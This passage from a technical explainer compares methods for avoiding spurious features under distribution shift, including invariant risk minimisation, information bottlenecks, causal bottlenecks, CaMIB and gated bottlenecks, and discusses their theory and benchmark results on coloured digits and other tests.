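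In the coloured digits, a model that follows colour should be 80% confident in one training environment and 90% in the other, so no single confidence level suits both. A model that follows shape can be 75% confident in both and incur no penalty. But following colour with 85% confidence gives a lower prediction error, so the penalty weight λ must exceed about 19 (with errors in nats) for shape to have the lower total loss.

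With the environment labels, one can therefore tell apart the two processes Lin and colleagues constructed, which look identical in the pooled data.

IRM can reject a spurious feature only if the feature's relation to the label differs between training environments. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), IRM did no better than ordinary training on coloured digits, although a model given greyscale images worked perfectly. One set of environments varied how often each label appeared in its first or second colour. If each label had its own pair of colours, as the description suggests, colour identified the label equally well in every environment, so IRM could not reject it. The penalty used to implement IRM can also fail to enforce the invariance IRM is meant to produce. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found such failures on coloured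 digits, most clearly when colour was the stable feature.

### When many rules work everywhere

Requiring one rule for all environments doesn't help if many rules are perfect in all of them. Ahuja and colleagues show this with an example that has two inputs, each 0 or 1. The stable input always matches the label, and the spurious one matches it 90% of the time. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and answers "yes" if the total exceeds half the sum of the weights.

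A classifier with weights of 1 on the stable input and 0.9 on the spurious one has a cut-off of 0.95. It is right on every training example, because in training the stable input alone determines whether the total exceeds the cut-off, so it satisfies IRM's condition. But if the spurious input later takes the value 3, as it might if a new background is greener than any in training, the total is 2.7 when the stable input is 0, and the classifier wrongly answers "yes".

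A bottleneck can select among these classifiers. With weights of 1 and 0.9, the total takes four values (0, 0.9, 1 and 1.9) and has 1.47 bits of entropy. Without the spurious input, it takes two values and has 1 bit of entropy. The accurate classifier with the lowest entropy therefore ignores the spurious input.

Their theorem for linear classifiers extends this to inputs that are an invertible linear mixture of stable and spurious features. As well as requiring that the stable features take no new values in use, and that the spurious ones are a linear function of them plus noise, it makes these assumptions:

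- A linear boundary on the stable features determines the label, apart from random errors at the same rate everywhere. No training example lies on the boundary or arbitrarily close to it.
- The stable features, and the noise in the spurious ones, have a limited range in training.

The bottleneck then gives the best possible result in every environment, even if the spurious features take values never seen in training, whereas IRM and ordinary training can fail.

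The condition that the stable features take no new values is essential. Ahuja and colleagues prove that without it, no algorithm can guarantee success in every environment, because several boundaries fit the training data and a new example may fall where they disagree. For example, if every ill wearer in training had a pulse above 75 and every healthy one a pulse below 65, the data wouldn't show how to classify a pulse of 70. Ordinary training succeeds in theory if every combination of stable and spurious values that occurs in use also occurred in training. Experiments by Puli and colleagues show that training can fall well short of this in practice.

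### When the stable features leave something unexplained

In the theorem for fully informative features, the bottleneck works without IRM. IRM becomes necessary when the stable features are only partly informative, because compression then tends to keep a spurious feature that supplies the missing information. Ahuja and colleagues prove for linear regression that IRM finds the right predictor in this case, with or without a bottleneck. But the guarantee requires environments that differ enough from one another, and more than twice as many of them as input dimensions, so an input of 20 numbers would need at least 41 environments.

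| Problem | Ordinary training | IRM | Bottleneck | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, stable features fully informative | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Regression, stable features partly informative | fails | succeeds | fails | succeeds |

Some problems need both invariance and compression. Suppose several clinics choose the type of watch by the wearer's pulse, as before, and also use straps whose colour matches illness more often at some clinics than at others. IRM can reject strap colour because its relation to illness varies between clinics. It can't reject a rule that uses both pulse and watch type, because watch type adds no information about illness at any clinic once the pulse is known. Compression can then remove watch type. Ahuja and colleagues give an abstract version of this example, and their combined method, IB-IRM, adds the variance penalty from IB-ERM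 to the IRM loss.

### Does the combination work in practice?

In one artificial test, a linear model has to tell cows from camels, and the background features are 100 times larger than the animal features. With three training environments, ordinary training misclassified 42% of test examples and IRM 45%, while the bottleneck made almost no errors with or without IRM. This suggests that compression can overcome a large difference in availability, at least in a linear model. With six environments, the bottleneck alone misclassified only 2%, but the bottleneck with IRM misclassified 43%, possibly because it has two penalty weights to tune and each method was tried with only 20 random settings.

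The next table gives percent accuracy on images. The spurious feature is colour in both digit tests and the background in the other two.

| Test | Stable features | Ordinary training | Bottleneck | IRM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, ten classes | fully informative | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Coloured digits, two classes | partly informative | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
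| Animals at a new camera location | presumably fully informative | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| Objects on new background colours | presumably fully informative | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

The pattern broadly matches the theory. With ten classes, where shape determines the label, the bottleneck gained 11.5 points and IRM gained about one. But a model trained on digits whose colours were unrelated to the label reached 99.0%, so the bottleneck closed less than a third of the gap to that model.

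With two classes, IRM produced nearly all of the gain, and the bottleneck alone did no better than chance. These scores also depend on penalty weights chosen using examples from the test environment. When the researchers chose the weights using only the training environments, every method scored below 20%, much as in WOODS.

Ahuja and colleagues recommend the combination when it's unclear how informative the stable features are. That makes sense in theory, but the combination did worse than the bottleneck alone on both sets of photographs. They didn't tune the penalties on the last test, so better settings might reduce the difference.

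### Knowledge of causes

Another approach changes what the representation has to preserve. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, minimise

I(X;Z) − β·I_c(Y | do(Z))

The first term is the usual compression penalty. The second term is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from setting Z by hand, which replaces the information Z carries about Y. β multiplies the second term here, so a larger β means less compression. Since Z is only a summary of X, setting Z means picking at random one of the inputs Z could stand for and setting X to it.

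In one of their examples, X consists of two inputs, X₁ and X₂, that are each 0 or 1. A third variable, W, is 0 or 3 with equal probability. The target is W half the time and W + X₁ + X₂ the other half. W also influences X₁. When W is 3 and X₂ is 1, X₁ is always 1. Otherwise, X₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

In the observed data, the input (0, 1) occurs only when W is 0, so the target averages 0.5. The input (1, 0) occurs with either value of W, and the target averages 2. An ordinary bottleneck with three available codes gives these two inputs different codes and groups (0, 1) with (0, 0). But if someone sets the inputs by hand, W no longer influences them, and both inputs lead to the same distribution of outcomes, with an average of 2. The causal bottleneck gives them the same code, and it found the correct grouping in 98% of runs.

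The researchers gave the compression penalty no weight in this comparison, and the methods compressed only because they had three codes for four inputs. The methods' choices therefore differ because of the new goal, not stronger compression.

The effects of interventions must be known or calculable from observed data. In this example, they are calculable because the data include W. The method estimates how the target depends on the inputs separately for each value of W, then averages the results, weighting each by how common that value is. An unrecorded common cause would generally make this calculation impossible. The experiments use small sets of discrete variables, and Simoes and colleagues leave continuous data to future work.

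Even with perfect causal knowledge, this goal is wrong for some predictors. A causal bottleneck in the pulse monitor would discard the type of watch, because giving someone a different watch doesn't make them ill. But it would also discard the pulse, because raising someone's pulse doesn't give them an infection. The method is better suited to choosing what to change, such as a treatment, than to detecting an illness from its symptoms.

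Later work applies related ideas to other problems. *GCIB* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds causal control to a bottleneck for graphs and reports better performance under distribution shift. *Causal Domain Adaptation* (Javidian) keeps prediction as the goal, in this case filling in a target variable that is missing from the data in a new setting, and derives an exact solution for linear Gaussian causal models.

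### Splitting the representation

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding*, try to separate causes from shortcuts without environment labels. Their model, CaMIB, judges sentiment, humour or sarcasm from text, audio and video. It works as follows:

1. A variational bottleneck compresses each of the three inputs, and the model combines the results.
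2. A small network divides the combined representation into a "causal" part and a "shortcut" part, by assigning each number a share between 0 and 1.
3. Training makes the causal part predict the label and pushes predictions from the shortcut part towards a uniform guess.
4. The model also adds the causal part of one example to the shortcut part of another, and must still predict the first example's label.

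None of these steps identifies a shortcut. If a word predicts sentiment in the training data, putting it in the causal part improves the prediction, while leaving it in the shortcut part makes it harder to get a uniform guess from that part. Mixing examples doesn't expose the mistake either, because the word stays with its original label. CausalRM's two codes have the same problem.

In CaMIB, Jiang and colleagues add what they call an instrumental variable and train the causal part to stay close to it. In statistics, an instrument must be related to the cause of interest, affect the target only through that cause, and be independent of hidden common causes. CaMIB computes its instrument from the input text, audio and video, so the instrument can contain the same shortcuts. To justify this, they assume that causal features reduce the loss and therefore receive more attention, but shortcuts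 also reduce the training loss.

One of the tests contains a known source of spurious correlation. It uses a version of CMU-MOSI, a collection of short video clips with sentiment ratings, in which the relation between words and sentiment differs substantially between training and test data. CaMIB classified 82.8% of the test clips correctly as negative or non-negative, compared with 79.5% for ITHP, an earlier bottleneck method, and 81.2% for the best of the other methods. On the ordinary version, CaMIB scored 88.2% and ITHP 86.1%. CaMIB's lead over ITHP grew from 2.1 to 3.3 points under the shift, an encouraging but modest increase.

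It isn't clear which part of CaMIB helped, because Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of removing each component only on the ordinary version. There, removing the instrument hurt performance the most, and removing the push towards uniform guesses hurt it the least. Results on the shifted version were also sensitive to how the losses were weighted.

### Environments that arrive one after another

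The Gated Information Bottleneck of Alesiani and colleagues uses several environments but doesn't need them all at once. In the first environment, the method trains the whole network and gives each feature a gate between 0 and 1. The loss penalizes the entropy of the gated features, and the method removes any feature whose gate falls below 0.5. In later environments, it freezes the rest of the network and adjusts only the gates. The method therefore depends on the network having put stable and spurious information in separate features.

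Their theoretical argument favours features whose distribution is the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues explain why this can be the wrong condition. If more wearers are ill in winter, raised pulses become more common, but the relationship between pulse and illness may stay the same. A method that required identical distributions would reject the pulse, whereas IRM would compare how the pulse relates to illness in each season. The colour tests also break the argument's independence assumption, because the researchers generate the colour from the label.

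Those tests do have a known shortcut, colour, which matches the label 60% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the last and 10% in the test. Shape matches the label 75% of the time throughout. With two training environments, the gated method scored 55.1% on digits, against 24.4% for ordinary training and 24.8% for IRM, both of which also received the environments in turn. Across similar tests with clothing, Japanese characters and letters, the gated method scored between 47.5% and 55.1%. These scores are much higher than those of the other methods, but they are close to the 50% expected from guessing and far below the 75% that shape allows.

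The order of the environments may explain much of the improvement. In the first one, shape predicts the label better than colour, so even an ordinary classifier should learn to rely on shape. The gated method then freezes its classifier, while ordinary training continues in an environment where colour predicts better. To isolate the effect of compression, one could freeze an ordinary network after the first environment and compare its score with the gated method's, then repeat the test with the environments in reverse order.

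### Better data

If engineers know which feature is spurious and have recorded it, they can break its link with the target directly. In the original monitor, the type of watch matches the outcome on 90% of nights. If they keep every night on which the two disagree and a random ninth of the nights on which they agree, the type of watch carries zero bits about illness. It is then a nuisance, and an ideal bottleneck removes it at any β above zero. However, only 20% of the nights remain.

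Counterfactual pairs, which show the same case with one thing changed, can make compression remove the harmful features without discarding data. For example, some people could wear both types of watch on the same night. A penalty on the difference between the two representations would then discourage the model from storing the watch type, even if watch type predicted illness in the rest of the data.

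Pairs can also help when nobody knows what changed. An earlier proof shows that pairs of data from before and after a random, unknown intervention can reveal the underlying causal model if it is possible to intervene on every hidden variable separately. Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, call this requirement highly restrictive in many systems.

When the training data is balanced so that a known shortcut no longer predicts the target, compression may add little protection against that shortcut. In the digit tests, the models trained with colours unrelated to the label scored 99.0% with ten classes and 70.4% with two, better than any method in the table. A bottleneck can still remove unlabelled nuisances such as sensor flicker, and it may reduce memorising when balancing has left a small dataset. It does not protect against a second, unrecorded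 shortcut, because that feature still predicts the target in the balanced data.
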